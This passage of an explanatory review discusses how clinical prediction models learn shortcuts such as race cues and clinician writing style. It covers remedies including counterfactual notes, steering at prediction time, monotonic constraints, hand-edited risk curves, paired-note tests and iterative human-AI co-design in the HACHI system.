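Some of the remaining clues reflected differences in disease. "Sickle" and "asthma" pointed to Black patients. Others reflected how nurses examine and describe people. "Pale", "reddened" and "bruising" pointed to white patients, and Adam and colleagues worry that staff may be missing these signs on darker skin. In Boston, the notes mentioned a husband for 64% of married white women and 50% of married Black women. When the researchers added a line containing the words "loving and caring" to one Black patient's note, a language model changed its prediction of the patient's race to white.

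A clinician reviewing a list of inputs would surely approve "pale" as a sign of illness. Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to judge race from ten redacted notes. The physicians were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and called about three-quarters of their answers complete guesses. The test doesn't fairly compare physicians with the models, because the researchers had chosen four notes that their model classified correctly, four that it got wrong and two on which it was unsure, so the model would also have scored about 50%. Still, the result suggests that clinicians can't be expected to notice when a redacted note reveals race.

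A model that could work out race might not use it, so Adam and colleagues simulated a case where race helps the prediction, using real notes from 2,014 Black and 2,014 white patients. They randomly assigned an invented condition to half the patients and made treatment for it less common among Black patients. A model trained on the redacted notes then recommended treatment to Black patients less often, reproducing about a third of the treatment gap. A 10-point gap in treatment led to a 3-point gap in recommendations, and a 30-point gap led to one of nearly 10 points.

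Removing information inside a model runs into the same difficulty. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarise hospital stays and tested whether its internal numbers could be used to predict which of five racial groups was in the patient's record. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. When the predictions used the numbers the model computes just before it starts writing, extra training reduced accuracy from about 23% to 20%. But a simple classifier that used an average of these numbers over the whole prompt was still right about 32% of the time.

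Some attributes are easier to isolate than others. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) found that one small model stores information about gender in a few specific places, while information about race is more spread out.

### Adding notes in which only the style changes

When a shortcut is spread too widely through a note to delete, researchers can try to make it useless for prediction. Deleting the name of Dr K's template, for example, would leave Dr K's vocabulary and phrasing. But if the training data also contained each patient's note as every other doctor would have written it, with the outcome unchanged, style would no longer predict who goes home.

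Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, estimate these *counterfactual* notes and train the model to reduce its average error over all of them:

$$\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\ell\big(h(\hat{x}_i(c)),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $\hat{x}_i(c)$ is the estimated note that clinician $c$ would have written about patient $i$, $h$ is the model, and $\ell$ measures the error. The label $y_i$ does not depend on $c$, because a different author doesn't change the patient's diagnosis.

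Asking a language model to imitate a clinician's style is risky. If that clinician mostly treats patients with high blood pressure and always records it, the model may add false blood pressure readings to other patients' notes. Feder and colleagues therefore match patients who have similar drugs and laboratory results. In their main experiments, they rewrite the list of numbers a language model uses to represent the text, rather than the text itself.

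Suppose patients A and B are similar and the same clinician wrote both progress notes, but Dr K wrote B's discharge summary. Two numbers represent each document. B's progress note is (0.3, 0.4) and B's summary is (0.7, 0.5), a change of (0.4, 0.1). Adding that change to A's progress note, (0.2, 0.5), gives (0.6, 0.6), an estimate of the summary Dr K would have written about A.

The researchers trained models on records from a Boston hospital and tested them on a separate collection of notes, which stood in for other hospitals. The counterfactual notes raised precision at identifying medical conditions in this collection by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8. They did not help on notes like the training data. Only a cruder method, asking a language model for more examples without any matching, helped slightly there. On the outside notes, the cruder method did worse than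 every technique designed for unfamiliar data.

A simpler remedy is to give more weight to patients who break the pattern, such as patients of Dr K who stayed in hospital. But if there are only five such patients, the model still has only five cases to learn from. Feder and colleagues compared the two approaches on restaurant reviews selected so that mentions of food correlated with the overall rating. Accuracy was 64% without correction, 68% with reweighting and 75% when a language model had rewritten matched reviews.

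The method assumes that matched patients differ only in who wrote about them. If Dr K picks the fittest patients by watching them walk, and the drugs and laboratory results don't reflect their fitness, the estimated change will include the effect of fitness as well as Dr K's writing style. The model would then learn to ignore some real evidence of recovery.

Counterfactual notes also work only for attributes that can change without changing the right answer, which excludes asthma in a patient with pneumonia. Researchers can probably judge this for writing style without help, but for most medical attributes they would need a clinician.

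### Correcting the answer at prediction time

Using counterfactual notes requires someone to name the shortcut and retrain the model. Trajectory-Guided Steering, a method from Sakib and colleagues, avoids both steps by adjusting some of the model's answers as the model produces them.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After any layer, software can calculate a margin, which is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". The method compares the margin at an early layer, around the point where the model first commits to an answer, with the margin at the last layer:

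- If the two margins favour different answers, it changes nothing.
- If they favour the same answer and the margin has grown by more than a set amount, it pushes further towards that answer.
- If they favour the same answer but the margin has not grown that much, it pushes against a "yes" and leaves a "no" alone.

The corrected margin is $m' = m + 2\alpha e$, where $m$ is the margin before correction, $\alpha$ is the strength of the correction (0.5 in the main experiment), and $e$ is the early margin, with its sign reversed when the method pushes against the answer. For example, if the early margin is 2.0 and the margin before correction is 1.2, pushing against the answer with $\alpha = 0.5$ gives 1.2 − 2.0 = −0.8, which changes the answer from "yes" to "no".

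Sakib and colleagues tested this on discharge summaries labelled for 16 diseases. It corrected 17.7% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. Because the model was right far more often than wrong, this meant roughly 390 answers corrected and 190 made wrong. The three prompt changes they tested for comparison all made more answers wrong than they corrected. For example, asking the model to reason step by step corrected 35.7% of errors but made 47.5% of correct answers wrong.

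The method also made the model less sensitive to the patient's stated gender. Changing the gender had changed the model's answer for 25.1% of summaries overall and 53.5% for high blood pressure; these shares fell to 21.5% and 38.0%. The method fixed 19.8% of the errors that depended on gender and 4.9% of the others. A uniform push towards the right answer fixed both kinds at about the same rate, which suggests that the difference did not arise because errors that depend on gender are easier to reverse.

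These figures may overstate the method's benefit. The researchers ran each summary with each gender in turn, so half the prompts gave a gender that the summary could contradict, and some of the errors would not arise in ordinary use. Pushing the model further towards the answer it already favours only widens that answer's lead, so it can't turn a "yes" into a "no". Corrections of that kind must come from cases where the model's written answer did not match its margin, perhaps because it wrote "questionable", which the prompt allowed. Part of the gain may therefore come from making the model give a definite answer.

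The method also broke more answers than it fixed for five of the 16 diseases, and for two of those five it made the answers more sensitive to gender. Choosing the strength of the correction takes labelled examples, because a strength that worked for the 16 diseases did slight harm when the task was detecting drug use. The method needs access to the model's internal layers, so a hospital that only sends prompts to an outside company's model could not use it. Sakib and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

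### What clinicians still have to decide

Trajectory-Guided Steering needs no information about the shortcut, but it also cannot distinguish acceptable patterns from unacceptable ones. Suppose "home tomorrow" makes a model increasingly confident from layer to layer that a patient will go home. The method would push the model further towards that answer. The patient does go home, so the test would count this as a success. The asthma link could remain in the same way, because the records support it.

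Someone also has to decide whether an attribute is irrelevant. Sakib and colleagues treat gender as irrelevant to all 16 diseases, reasoning that the evidence in the summary determines the answer. But gout is much more common in men, and a doctor reading an ambiguous summary might reasonably consider that. Counting fixes and breaks also involves a medical judgement, because it gives a missed case of heart failure the same weight as a false label of gout.

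Clinicians may also disagree with engineers about how much to remove. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* points out that doctors use information about hospital routine too. A radiologist, for example, wants to know who ordered a scan and why. The paper also warns that removing any information the rest of the record doesn't repeat will probably make predictions worse, and that removing every unstable pattern could be disastrous. A surgeon who is asked to strike out "home tomorrow" should therefore first see how much worse the predictions are likely to get. In AuditBERT-Discharge, the retrained model missed 11 more of every 100 next-day discharges.

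## Turning medical knowledge into constraints

Deleting an input also removes any accurate information it contains. Doctors who treat prostate cancer would not delete a tumour's stage from the record, because cancer that has spread further is more dangerous. If a model predicts longer survival for a worse stage, they want it to keep using stage but predict shorter survival for worse stages. A *constraint*, a condition the model must meet regardless of the data, can require this. Researchers have tested constraints mainly on tabular records, where stage has its own column.

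### Rules about direction

A *monotonic* constraint lets the prediction move in only one direction as an input rises. XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, a manual page for a popular program that builds boosted trees, defines an increasing constraint on an input $x$ as

$$f(x_1,\dots,x,\dots,x_n)\;\le\; f(x_1,\dots,x',\dots,x_n)\quad\text{whenever } x\le x'$$

The other inputs are the same on both sides. If $f$ is the predicted risk of death and $x$ is cancer stage, moving a patient to a higher stage and changing nothing else must never lower the predicted risk. A decreasing constraint reverses the first inequality. Both constraints allow the prediction to stay the same, so a model that ignores stage also satisfies them.

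The definition covers every patient, but researchers often check only an average curve. To draw one, they set every patient's stage to T1 and average the predictions, then do the same for T2 and so on. The average can hide violations, as in this invented example:

| Predicted risk of death | Stage set to T1 | Stage set to T2 | Stage set to T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
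| Patient B | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

The average rises at each step, but the model rates T2 as safer than T1 for patient B. A doctor treating patient B would see only that patient's prediction.

### How a model obeys the rule

Each decision tree in a boosted model splits the patients into groups with yes-or-no questions and gives each final group a number. The model adds up each patient's numbers across the trees, so it satisfies the constraint if every tree does.

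When a tree splits on a constrained input such as stage, the software rejects any split that would give the higher-stage group the lower risk. Later splits could still undo this order, so the software also passes limits down the tree. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) gives an example in which the lower side of a split gets 0.3 and the higher side 0.6. LightGBM, a similar program, at that time used the midpoint, 0.45, as a ceiling for every later group on the lower side and a floor for every later group on the higher side.

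This can be stricter than necessary. In the example, one group on the lower side has a true value of 0.7, while comparable cases on the higher side have 0.8. Predicting 0.7 would not break the rule, but the ceiling forces the prediction down to 0.45. Auguste and colleagues designed looser limits and a rule that discourages early splits on constrained inputs. On census data, these changes reduced the model's error by at most about 1%, so the unnecessary strictness had little effect on accuracy there.

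Neural networks have no splits to reject, so researchers usually add a penalty to the training loss. Gupta, Shukla and colleagues (2019), in *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?*, use a penalty that, for a single constrained input $s$, amounts to

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \sum_{i}\max\!\left(0,\,-\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial s}\right)$$

The derivative is the slope of the prediction for person $i$ as $s$ increases. A slope of 0.2 adds nothing to the loss, and a slope of −0.3 adds 0.3. Ross and colleagues' "right for the right reasons" loss discourages any sensitivity to a marked input, whereas this loss discourages only sensitivity in the wrong direction. *DIM* (2025) squares each violation, which penalizes large violations disproportionately more, and multiplies the total by an adjustable weight.

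A penalty makes violations less likely but doesn't rule them out. Gupta and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000, with a penalty whenever its prediction fell as education rose. The trained network followed the rule across the whole range of education for 85.6% of people. A network whose structure guarantees the rule had a slightly higher AUROC (0.917 against 0.908) but took about 16 times as long to train. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) describes how to get a guarantee from an ordinary network by raising the weight of the penalty and retraining until a mathematical check proves that no violation remains.

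### The Stanford prostate cancer study

Vallon and colleagues asked clinicians for the rules themselves. The study used tabular records of 85,432 US patients who were diagnosed with prostate cancer in 2004 or 2005 and had surgery or radiotherapy. The model predicted from 23 inputs whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment. Of these patients, 74.9% were.

Five clinicians answered a survey on how an increase in each input would affect survival if the others stayed the same. The researchers picked out the inputs for which most of the five expected survival always to rise or always to fall, and discussed these with their main clinical collaborator. They settled on nine, all of which should lower survival as they increase:

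- age and a score for other illnesses;
- T, N and M stage (the extent of the original tumour, spread to lymph nodes, and spread elsewhere) and the overall stage group;
- the level of PSA, a protein in the blood that prostate tumours raise;
- the primary and secondary Gleason patterns, which grade how abnormal the cancer cells look.

An XGBoost model trained without constraints on 68,345 patients broke these rules. Its average curves for T stage, PSA and the secondary Gleason pattern went up and down, even in ranges with many patients. Retraining with the nine constraints removed the reversals and left AUROC at 0.77. Vallon and colleagues judged violations on average curves, which may have hidden other violations by the unconstrained model for individual patients.

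The researchers then trained both kinds of model on 300 random samples at each of 18 sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients. The constrained models predicted better with 100 or 200 training patients, where the clinicians' knowledge made up for the shortage of data. With larger samples, both kinds performed equally well. Their predictions for individual patients became more similar as the samples grew, but the differences levelled off without disappearing. This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described, and it lets developers choose the model that clinicians prefer without losing accuracy.

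When Vallon and colleagues reversed all nine constraints, so that predicted survival had to rise with age, stage and the rest, the model performed significantly worse at every sample size. The clinicians' directions therefore agree with the records on the whole. Because the constraints were all reversed together, the test doesn't establish whether each one is right, and a wrong constraint on a weakly predictive input might not hurt performance.

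### Could clinicians recognise the constrained model?

Vallon and colleagues also tested whether clinicians could tell the two kinds of model apart without seeing any curves. If clinicians can, researchers could train a risk model on their preferences, as companies do with chatbots.

Six clinicians each assessed 36 patients, 216 in all. They first watched a ten-minute video and answered ten questions to check that they could read SHAP bar charts. For each patient, they then saw two charts in random order, one from a constrained model and one from an unconstrained model, without knowing how the models differed. Each chart showed the five inputs that most affected the model's prediction and how far each one raised or lowered it. The clinicians chose the chart they thought showed the better prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

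The researchers made the differences easier to spot than usual. They trained the models on only 400 patients, used nine pairs of models whose explanations differed unusually widely, and drew half the patients from those with the largest differences.

The main result is that clinicians chose the constrained model more often when the two explanations differed more. Each extra unit of difference multiplied the odds of choosing it by about 1.34 (log-odds coefficient 0.29, p = 0.031), which would raise a 50% probability to 57%. Vallon and colleagues regard this as first evidence that training risk models on clinicians' preferences is feasible.

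Overall, according to an appendix, the clinicians chose the constrained model only 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), which is no better than chance. They were also no more confident when they chose it (2.62 on average) than when they chose the unconstrained one (2.65). If preference for the constrained model rises with the difference between the explanations but averages slightly under half, the clinicians must have leaned towards the unconstrained model when the explanations were similar. Preferences this noisy would be a poor basis for training.

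The problem may lie more with the format than with the clinicians. A bar chart for a patient with stage T2 shows how much that stage contributed to the prediction, but not how the prediction would change at T3, so it can't directly show a violation. If stage is not among the top five inputs, the chart omits it. Clinicians as a group could state the rules in a survey but had trouble recognising a model that followed them. Asking for rules therefore looks like the better use of their time, although only one clinician saw each patient and six is a small sample.

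### When the records contradict the rule

In the prostate records, the clinicians' rules mostly matched what had happened to patients. Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) report a harder case in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*. They used tabular data from a UK trial of early bladder cancer to predict whether the cancer would come back in 435 patients. They took the directions for seven of the 18 inputs from published European risk systems instead of surveying clinicians.

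The cancer came back in 45.1% of patients with the least advanced tumours (stage Ta) but in only 28.4% of those at the more advanced stage T1. It also came back less often in patients with carcinoma in situ, a flat, aggressive form. This is probably because doctors treated the more dangerous cancers more intensively, as they did with asthmatic patients who had pneumonia. The trial could not confirm this because it had no measure of treatment that was independent enough of the cancer's severity.

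Abbas and colleagues looked for violations one patient at a time by making one input worse by a single step, leaving the others unchanged, and checking whether the predicted risk fell. In an XGBoost model without constraints, it fell in 74.3% of cases for stage and 90.2% for carcinoma in situ. It also fell in 19.7% of cases for the number of tumours, although patients with more tumours had more recurrences in the trial. Treatment can't easily explain the result for the number of tumours, which may be due to the small number of patients.

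The usual checks did not reveal any of this. AUROC was 0.718 without constraints and 0.723 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Recalibrating the unconstrained model did not remove the reversals, and the usual SHAP plots of the most important inputs did not show them.

The constraints removed every violation, but they did not make the model predict a higher risk for advanced tumours. Of the 18 inputs, stage dropped to 17th in importance and carcinoma in situ to last. The pattern in the records ran opposite to the direction the constraints allowed, so the trained model gave these two inputs almost no effect and got its accuracy from the others. Abbas and colleagues consider this safer than a reversed effect, which seems right if doctors will use the model to decide on treatment. But a doctor who expects a higher risk for T1 still won't get it, because the records lack evidence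 on how these patients would do with less treatment, and a constraint can't supply it.

A constraint can also fail when an unconstrained input contains the same information. For example, a model may be constrained so that a higher stage can't lower the predicted risk. If a summary score that includes stage is left unconstrained, the model can still learn the reversed link from the score. Abbas and colleagues therefore removed such scores before training.

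### Editing a risk curve by hand

A direction is only a small part of what a doctor knows about, say, body temperature. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built a tool called GAM Changer that lets doctors redraw the whole curve. It works on generalized additive models, the readable kind that Caruana and colleagues trained on pneumonia records:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b+\sum_{j} f_j(x_j)$$

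Here $p$ is the predicted risk, $b$ is a fixed starting value, and each $f_j$ is a curve showing how far input $x_j$ raises or lowers the total. A doctor can select part of a curve and smooth it, flatten it, set it to zero, or make it rise or fall steadily. The tool immediately recalculates accuracy and shows which kinds of patients the edit affects. It also keeps a history, so anyone can see the reason for an edit and reverse it.

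A doctor on the team edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, trained on records of 26,564 patients. The temperature curve had the expected U-shape, with more risk at both extremes, but also had features that made no medical sense:

- Risk peaked at 96°F, although a child at 95°F should be in no less danger. The doctor smoothed the peak away.
- Risk dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down before treating for sepsis. The doctor flattened the dip so that the model would not make these children look healthier than they were.
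- Risk wobbled between 104 and 105.5°F. The doctor made it rise steadily.

For breathing rate, the doctor used a tool that makes risk rise steadily above the normal range while changing the curve as little as possible. The doctor rejected a straight line, which would have erased the original curve's plateau at moderately fast rates. Those rates are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who probably don't have sepsis.

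The team also edited the pneumonia model. The model's predicted risk dropped sharply after age 100, so they raised it to match the risk for slightly younger patients. On a sample of 5,000 patients, this change caused two more errors, lowering accuracy by 0.0004. Both errors were among the 28 patients the edit affected, who were disproportionately women. The team also set the asthma curve to zero, which gave asthmatic patients an average risk, though they acknowledged that the true risk might be higher.

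Such a small loss of accuracy is little evidence that an edit is right, because harmful edits that affect only rare kinds of patients would also reduce accuracy only slightly. Wang and colleagues planned to monitor the sepsis model in a hospital, but their study does not report patient outcomes. Some edits also reflect values rather than facts. The doctor left the predicted risk high for extreme blood pressures that were probably measurement errors, because missing a case of sepsis is worse than a false alarm. Wang and colleagues would edit differently for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

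Editing also changes only the selected curve. If the pneumonia model had a separate input for asthma medicine, that input's curve could still lower the predicted risk even with the asthma curve set to zero. The method needs a model made of readable curves, so it can't be applied directly to a model that reads whole notes.

### Why medical knowledge is hard to encode

Even when the data are numbers in columns, much of what doctors know doesn't fit a rule about direction. For example, both too little and too much potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm. In *Admission Serum Potassium Levels in Hospitalized Patients and One-Year Mortality* (2019), Thongprayoon, Cheungpasitporn and colleagues followed 73,983 patients of a US hospital. The first three columns below show their results. The last two show the closest fit to those death rates under each possible constraint, found by merging neighbouring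 bands that break the rule and giving them their shared average.

| Potassium (mEq/L) | Patients | Died within a year | Fit if risk may never fall | Fit if risk may never rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 or less | 700 | 22.6% | 11.7% | 22.6% |
| 3.0–3.4 | 3,943 | 16.4% | 11.7% | 16.4% |
| 3.5–3.9 | 17,315 | 12.1% | 11.7% | 12.2% |
| 4.0–4.4 | 29,815 | 10.6% | 11.7% | 12.2% |
| 4.5–4.9 | 16,381 | 12.4% | 12.4% | 12.2% |
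| 5.0–5.4 | 4,463 | 18.6% | 18.6% | 12.2% |
| 5.5 or more | 1,366 | 25.8% | 25.8% | 12.2% |

A doctor who thinks only of high potassium might ask that predicted risk never fall as potassium rises. The model would then give patients with dangerously low potassium a risk of 11.7%, about half the true figure. The opposite rule would similarly underestimate the risk for patients with dangerously high potassium. Overall scores would hardly reveal the mistake. The first rule would worsen the Brier score only from 0.1088 to 0.1090, because few patients have very low potassium.

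The remedy is to split the input in two. *Potassium levels and the risk of all-cause and cardiovascular mortality*, a review of studies of patients with heart and circulatory disease, reports the lowest risk of death at a potassium level of around 4.2. An engineer could replace potassium with its shortfall below 4.2 and its excess above 4.2, and require that the predicted risk never fall as either grows.

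**Effects depend on treatment and other conditions.** Thongprayoon and colleagues left out patients on long-term dialysis, whose potassium builds up between sessions. In *Serum Potassium and Mortality Risk in Hemodialysis Patients*, the risk of death was lowest when potassium was about 5.1 before a session, and almost 1.4 times as high at 4.0. A rule that risk never falls as potassium rises above 4.2 would therefore be wrong for dialysis patients between 4.2 and 5.1. The constraint would need a different turning point for them, and perhaps others for other groups. Each exception takes more of a clinician's time, and there are fewer patients to check it against.

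**"All else equal" may describe no real patient.** The survey by Vallon and colleagues asked what happens when one input rises and the others stay fixed. But stage group summarises T, N and M stage. A tumour that has grown into neighbouring organs (T4) cannot leave the patient in stage group II, so nobody has observed the effect of moving from T2 to T4 while the group stays at II. Clinicians answering the question probably imagine a sicker patient whose other results are worse too, whereas the constraint holds those results fixed. The average curves have the same flaw, because drawing them means assigning T4 to every patient in the test data, including those in group II.

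**Guidelines change.** Abbas and colleagues took their directions partly from European risk tables for bladder cancer, which predate the long courses of BCG (a treatment that stimulates the immune system in the bladder) that many patients now receive. In more recent patients, the tables' score for ranking who will relapse can fall to 0.554, where 0.5 is guessing. Abbas and colleagues also cite research in which stage and grade no longer predicted recurrence in patients on long-term BCG, though they still predicted progression and death. So the rule that a higher stage means more recurrence may be outdated for these patients, rather than true but obscured by the trial. A hospital that builds a rule into a model needs to record the rule's source and date, and review it when treatment changes.

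### Stage has no fixed place in a note

XGBoost attaches a constraint to a column, but a model that reads notes has no column for stage. One note may give the stage as "T3", another may say that the tumour "extends through the capsule", and a third may mention T3 only to rule it out. A penalty on slopes doesn't help either. Developers can measure how a network's prediction responds to small changes in the numbers that represent "T3", but no particular change in those numbers corresponds to "a slightly higher stage".

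Language models can fail to learn the order of numbers in text. In *What Do You See in this Patient?*, van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021) found that small language models predicted a higher risk of an irregular heartbeat for 73-year-olds than for 74-year-olds. The models had learned about each age as a separate word, without learning that 74 follows 73.

One way around this is to put a layer of *concepts* between the note and the prediction. A person or a language model first answers set questions about the note, such as "Has the tumour spread beyond the prostate?", and a simple model predicts from the answers. An engineer can then constrain each answer like any other column, for instance by fixing the sign of its weight. The sepsis model in GAM Changer had a crude version of this. Besides seven measurements, it used 83 yes-or-no inputs for whether words like "fever" or "pain" appeared in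 the brief statement of why the child had come.

The guarantee covers only the step from answers to prediction. If the first step records "no evidence of T3 disease" as T3, the predicted risk may go up when it shouldn't, even though the model satisfies its constraint. The simple model also can't use anything in the note that the questions don't cover.

The other remedy leaves the model alone and tests it with paired notes that differ in one respect. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced this kind of behavioural testing for language models in general. For the invented spine patient, a surgeon might write:

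| Original note | Changed note | Predicted chance of going home tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Walked to the door with one nurse | Could not stand | must not rise |
| Pain controlled with tablets | Pain not controlled with tablets | must not rise |
| Dr K short-stay template | (line deleted) | must stay the same |

These pairs can express rules about direction and about what a model should ignore, and the surgeon can write them in ordinary clinical language. They work on any model that returns a prediction, even one that a hospital can access only through an outside company.

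van Aken and colleagues brought the method to clinical notes. They changed the patient's age, gender or ethnicity in 9,829 admission notes and compared the predictions of three models. The models had similar AUROCs for death in hospital, from 0.83 to 0.84, but behaved differently. One followed age closely, while another hardly used it except in patients over 90. All three predicted a lower risk of death if the note called the patient transgender. The training data contained only seven such cases, and van Aken and colleagues suspect that the models had picked up on the patients' relatively young age. The model with the best scores reacted most strongly to gender and ethnicity when predicting diagnoses.

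They deliberately didn't say which way any prediction should move, because the recorded diagnoses may reflect biased care. Their tests therefore show that a model uses ethnicity, but not whether that is acceptable for a given disease. They call for medical professionals to help define which patterns are desirable. The surgeon does this in the last column of the table.

Once someone has stated the direction, the pairs could also be used in training, with a penalty like the one for neural networks. If the model gives the original note a 0.30 chance and the "could not stand" note 0.36, the penalty would be 0.06. This would discourage violations without ruling them out, and it would only work for changes like those someone had written down. The edited notes must also be consistent, so a surgeon who changes "walked to the door" to "could not stand" must check that the note doesn't later describe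 a walk down the corridor.

A model can pass such tests and still predict poorly. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, for the chance that intensive care patients would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They made the breathing measurements worse or better and kept everything else the same. The estimate rose in at least 97% of cases when the measurements got worse, and fell in 87% to 92% of cases when they improved. On the patients' unaltered records, the model's AUROC was 0.545, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

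## Revising a model over several rounds of feedback

Constraints and paired test notes require clinicians to state in advance what a model should and should not do. Often they can't, because people discover what they want from a model by seeing what it does. A surgeon who asks for predictions based on signs of recovery may not think to rule out Dr K's template until a model has used it. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, call this the "gulf of envisionment" and argue that instructions written once, at the start, cannot solve it. They built a system called HACHI, in which a team reviews a model, comments on it and gets a new one. They tested it at the University of California, San Francisco.

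### From a remark to a change

A remark does not change a model until an engineer turns it into something the training procedure can use. Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on incorporating expert feedback into model updates*, sort feedback by its scope. Some of it applies to the whole task ("ignore who wrote the note"), and some to single cases ("this patient went home because she could walk"). The engineer can respond to either kind by changing one of three things:

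- *The data*: add, remove, relabel or reweight training examples.
- *The objective*: add a penalty or constraint to the quantity that training minimises.
- *The model*: limit the form it can take, including which inputs it may use, or edit its weights directly.

An engineer can respond to the same remark in any of three ways. In Chen and colleagues' example, a public official wants a project's predicted chance of funding to rise with population. The engineer can add or remove examples, penalise models that break this rule, or search only among models that obey it. If a surgeon objects to Dr K's template, the engineer could delete the template line from the notes, apply Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty to it, or build a model with no input that refers to it.

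Chen and colleagues leave open how an engineer should choose between these changes and note that much of the work they reviewed did not involve experts from outside computing. They also warn that feedback may achieve little if the expert cares only about accuracy on patients like those in the training data, since training already aims for that.

### A model made of yes-or-no questions

HACHI's models predict from *concepts*, which are yes-or-no questions such as "Does the note mention the patient experiencing a headache?" Each question has a weight, and the model adds up the weights of those answered "yes":

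$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b+\sum_{j} w_j c_j$$

This is the formula for the models that GAM Changer edits, with a single weight $w_j$ in place of each curve. The answer $c_j$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and $p$ and $b$ are again the predicted risk and a fixed starting value. In the final model for head injuries, unconsciousness has a weight of 1.58 and altered mental status has a weight of 0.73. If the other answers are the same, the predicted odds of a brain injury are therefore about ten times higher for a child with both than for a child with neither ($e^{1.58+0.73} \approx 10$). A doctor could answer the questions at the bedside without a language model.

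An AI agent, meaning a language model that works through a series of steps by itself, chooses the questions:

1. It reads each note and lists short key phrases, with synonyms and broader terms.
2. It uses a simple statistical model to find the phrases most associated with the outcome, and proposes a first set of questions based on them and on its own medical knowledge.
3. It answers every question for every note and fits the weights on the training patients.
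4. It tries to replace one question at a time. It looks for phrases that explain what the other questions miss, proposes new questions, and keeps the one that gives the best score on a separate group of validation patients. It repeats this step ten times.

The team then looks at a web page that shows the chosen questions, the agent's answers for each patient, the patients with wrong predictions, and the model's score. Clinicians and data scientists meet to discuss it, and the data scientists turn the remarks from the meeting into new instructions or code for the next round.

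### Four rounds on head injuries in children

A CT scan can reveal a brain injury, but its radiation can cause cancer, so emergency doctors want to scan only the children who need it. The team of one children's emergency doctor, one clinical data analyst and three data scientists collected notes from two campuses of one children's hospital on 400 children with a brain injury and 400 without. They asked for a model with five concepts.

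| Round | Concepts, with their weights | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of consciousness (2.70), brain bleed (1.74), neurological event (1.58), note mentions a coma score (1.23), free of seizures (1.10) | 0.92 |
| 2 | Loss of consciousness (3.46), normal coma score and aged at least 2 (1.50), seizures (1.04), altered mental status (0.82), normal cranial nerves (−0.65) | 0.90 |
| 3 | Loss of consciousness (4.34), history of mild brain injury (1.41), bruise at the back of the head (1.21), vision changes (1.07), intact memory (−0.53) | 0.90 |
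| 4 | Unconsciousness (1.58), altered mental status (0.73), headaches (0.25), head trauma (0.08), walking normally (−0.22) | 0.91 |

**After round 1**, the team objected to "brain bleed", because doctors usually learn of a bleed only from a scan. The researchers had tried to prevent this kind of leakage by keeping only the history and examination section of the emergency doctors' notes, and only those other notes that staff had written before the child's CT scan. But many of the children had come from another emergency department, which had already diagnosed the injury, so the notes could still mention a bleed found on a scan done elsewhere.

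The team removed every patient who already had scan results, keeping 304 of the 400 children with a brain injury. Banning the phrase "brain bleed" would have been simpler but probably less effective, since the agent could have found another sign that a child had arrived with a diagnosis. The remark revealed the problem, but the team had to investigate the records to find out which change would fix its cause.

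The team also objected that "note mentions a coma score" describes how staff write rather than the child's condition. They told the agent to begin every question with "Does the note mention the patient having".

After round 2, the team noticed that a normal coma score raised the predicted risk, although it should be reassuring. The model may still have been using the same shortcut, despite the reworded question. If doctors record the score mainly when they are worried, even a normal score is a sign that the doctor was worried. In round 1, being free of seizures had also raised the predicted risk, but the study records no objection to it at that stage.

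The data scientists responded by changing the agent's selection rule so that a new concept had to both improve the score and have a weight in the expected direction. This resembles a monotonic constraint, except that the language model supplied the directions from its medical knowledge. The team judged the directions in the resulting model to be reasonable, but the study doesn't report whether anyone checked the concepts the rule rejected. If the language model's medical knowledge was wrong, the rule could exclude a valid concept without anyone noticing.

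After round 3, the team calculated AUROC separately for each campus. It was 0.93 at Oakland but only 0.71 at Mission Bay. Oakland supplied about three times as many patients and, as a trauma centre, receives more severely injured children. Loss of consciousness distinguished injured from uninjured children well at Oakland but not at Mission Bay. The model nevertheless relied on it so heavily that a "yes" multiplied the predicted odds of a brain injury by about 77.

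For round 4 the team gave the two campuses equal weight in training, so an error on a Mission Bay child counted about three times as much as an error on an Oakland child. After retraining, a "yes" to unconsciousness multiplied the odds by only about five. AUROC stayed at 0.93 at Oakland and rose to 0.80 at Mission Bay, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Because both campuses supplied training data, the result doesn't show how the model would do at a hospital outside that data.

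The "head trauma" concept first looked like a mistake to the team because every child was supposed to have a head injury. The agent's answers showed that about 5% of the notes described only a suspected injury that nobody had witnessed, for example in an abandoned child. After reviewing these answers, the team accepted the concept.

### Three rounds on kidney injury after surgery

The second team wanted to predict which adults would develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within a week of general surgery. An anaesthesiologist, a data analyst and two data scientists used preoperative notes on 800 patients who developed the injury and 800 who did not, and asked for ten concepts.

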